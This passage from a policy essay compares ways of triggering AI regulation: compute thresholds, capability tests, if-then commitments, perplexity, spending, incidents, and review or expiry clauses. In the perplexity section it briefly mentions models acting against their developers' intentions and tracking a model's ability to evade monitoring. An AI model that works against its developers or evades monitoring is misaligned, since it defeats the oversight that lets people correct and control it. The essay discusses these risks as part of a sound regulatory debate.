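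*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, though a commenter there adds that the largest Claude models may still exceed 10^26. If Anthropic has trained even one model above that threshold, SB 53 covers the company, but it must publish reports only on new models that are themselves above the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford a training run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, while the leading developers move on to larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a regulator with few experts would spend its time on models that no longer matter. Critics of SB 1047 raised the same problem, and a late amendment limited the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million in compute.

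A legislature can't keep covering the same capability and also cover only the leading developers by moving the compute threshold. Suppose it started at 10^26 FLOP and lowered the threshold sixfold each year to keep covering the same capability. After three years the threshold would be about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and a training run of that size costs less than $1 million at current prices. The law would then cover many small companies and some universities. To keep covering only the leading developers, the legislature would have to raise the threshold every year, and the law would stop covering models as capable as last year's best.

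### Catching whoever gets there first

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all this and reply that a threshold is meant to cover whichever developer reaches a capability first. That developer is normally one of the biggest spenders, so the law lets the government see each new danger when it first appears. On this view, it matters little that Kimi K2.5 falls below the EU's threshold, because GPT-5 was well above the threshold and had reached about the same level of capability five months earlier.

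The reply works better for the EU than for California. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used about a third less compute than California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish's disclosure is stronger evidence because it comes from a developer and concerns models that advanced the frontier. If the first model with a new ability can use less compute than California's threshold, the threshold is too high even for its narrower purpose.

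Regulating the first developer to reach a capability provides only a warning about misuse, because someone who downloads a model like Kimi K2.5 gets none of the safeguards that the law required for GPT-5.

The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can designate a sufficiently capable model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, but this comes too late if the developer has already published the weights.

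### What counts as training

Compute is also hard to count. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the lost work should count. They ask the same about the compute used to produce artificial training text. If a model keeps learning after its release, running it is also a form of training. Different states may answer these questions differently, and a company could then arrange its accounts to keep a model just below the threshold. Regulators would have to audit training runs to detect this.

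The question about artificial text matters most for distillation. A developer that trains a model on Claude's answers benefits from Anthropic's compute, but none of that compute appears in the developer's own total.

A count of training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses for each answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, could outperform many frontier models at programming, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer can run dozens or hundreds of small models together on one task, and that nobody should assume this is safer than running one big model.

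### Tests of dangerous capability

A capability test measures what legislators care about. If the law applies to any model that can build a sophisticated cyber attack, it doesn't matter how much compute the developer used. The US executive order of June 2026 uses classified cyber tests to decide which models its voluntary framework covers.

A trigger based on testing a model's abilities operates later than one based on compute, because testers need a model to test. Dangerous abilities tend to arise during training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that this is also when they are hardest to assess. Testing at the end of training still leaves time to add safeguards to a closed model or to stop a release of weights, but it does not protect the weights from theft during training.

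Tests also stop working as models improve. A trigger needs a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones, but the best models of April 2026 had already exceeded the range of the British government's cyber tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

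Developers would also have a reason to test carelessly, and even tests done in good faith are sometimes wrong. Suppose that 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the rest. For every 100 models, it will flag 4 dangerous ones and 9 or 10 harmless ones, and miss 1 dangerous one. That error rate is tolerable if a flag leads to extra monitoring, but much less so if it leads to a ban.

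Regulators can combine the two kinds of trigger. Compute is an easy way to decide which developers must run tests, and regulators can then use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The EU's law already does the first part by requiring developers to test models that cross its compute threshold.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain ability. The developer chooses the safeguards before testing the model, when there is no finished product to defend. Anthropic had made such a commitment before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025.

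The wording of a commitment matters, since Anthropic acted on a danger that it could not rule out but had not proved. A rule that begins "if tests show that the model is dangerous" rewards a developer for careless testing. Changing the condition to "unless the developer can show that the model is safe enough" penalizes careless testing instead, but causes more false alarms.

A company can rewrite a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. California's SB 53 makes this harder by requiring large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use and to follow their own frameworks. The state enforces these frameworks but lets each company set its own thresholds, so a cautious developer may take on stricter duties than a careless one.

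### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all the leading developers share limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the proposal to keep superintelligence under human control, not to prevent misuse, but a law against misuse could also measure AI's capability relative to people.

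That yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends as a common measure for comparing developers. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p₁, the one after that p₂, and so on for N tokens, its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

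and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a trigger. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train a model, the model needs less compute but its perplexity still improves, so the model can't slip past a perplexity trigger. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers perplexity much better than compute for this reason. Perplexity is also available early. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss, from which perplexity is calculated, an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

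Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doubts that a limit on loss would be enough by itself, because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 for overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

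OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scores about 154, at least 28 points higher than GPT-4. A perplexity trigger would have treated the two models as nearly equal.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. A limit on pre-training would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he believes carries a greater risk that models will act against their developers' intentions. He would track loss together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

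Comparing companies is also difficult, because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. A regulator would need a common test text and would have to keep it out of every developer's training data. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

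### Spending and incidents

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who propose regulating developers instead of models, suggest a trigger based on spending. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a law would apply before the company trains its next model. Companies already keep accounts, and a spending threshold needs changing less often than a technical one.

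Companies could still relabel their spending. Westover and Sheffield (2026) address the same problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which concerns a plan to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies exclude work that matters. The equivalent for a spending trigger would be to count all of a company's AI research, including what it calls safety work.

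The larger weakness is that capable developers can spend much less than $1 billion. Z.ai spent only about a fifth of that on research computing over roughly a year, and later published GLM-5.3. A lower threshold would cover such developers, but also many companies that have never built anything dangerous.

Reported incidents give the firmest evidence because the event has already happened, but they also come last. An incident trigger suits a law that tightens existing duties, for example by requiring outside audits after a serious attack. However, companies that know a report will bring stricter rules have a reason to describe an incident as minor, and misuse of downloaded models would often go unreported.

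| Trigger | Earliest point at which it can operate | Who can measure it | How a developer might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | The developer, with checks by data centres or auditors | Use more efficient methods, distil another model or count favourably |
| Capability test | During or after training | The developer, a government institute or a private tester | Test too little or choose easy tests |
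| Perplexity | During training | The developer; outsiders with access to the model | Worsen the score without weakening the model, or rely on later training |
| Spending | Before training | Accountants and tax authorities | Split the company or relabel the work |
| Incidents | After misuse or a near miss | The developer, victims and investigators | Fail to look, or play the incident down |

### Who takes the measurements

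Most of these measurements begin inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators inside the company access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR has already had unusual access, but in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions existed, which may be enough for a public assessment. But a regulator that has to defend a decision in court would need to see the evidence itself, under a duty of secrecy.

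Private testers paid by developers would have the conflict of interest that Stout sees in credit-rating agencies. Lorica (2026) shares that concern in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* and prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail and has independent standards to test them against.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

Any trigger will go out of date, so a law can include a way to correct it. A review clause requires officials to re-examine a rule by a set date, while the rule stays in force. An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

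SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The first review is due less than a month after McCandlish's disclosure, which is directly relevant to the 10^26 threshold. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass an amendment to change the definitions.

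The EU can move faster because the Commission can change the compute threshold without reopening the Act. However, Kolt and colleagues found that the Act and other prominent AI frameworks do not specify what information should lead to a change. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, since nobody can list every contingency in advance. But it leaves a regulator free to ignore strong evidence. A legislature could prevent that by requiring the regulator to explain publicly whenever it leaves the threshold unchanged.

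Expiry clauses are a stronger protection against a rule made too early, because a useless rule disappears without anyone having to repeal it. Legislators often renew them, though. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set an end date for 16 of its surveillance powers, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Useful laws can also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed for about six weeks from the end of September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it in time.

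The choice of clause should depend on whether wrongly ending a rule or wrongly keeping it would do more harm. A review clause suits a duty to report incidents, because if the duty lapsed, the government would lose its warning of the next attack. A power to block releases can do far more damage in the wrong hands or at the wrong time, so it should expire unless a majority votes to keep it.
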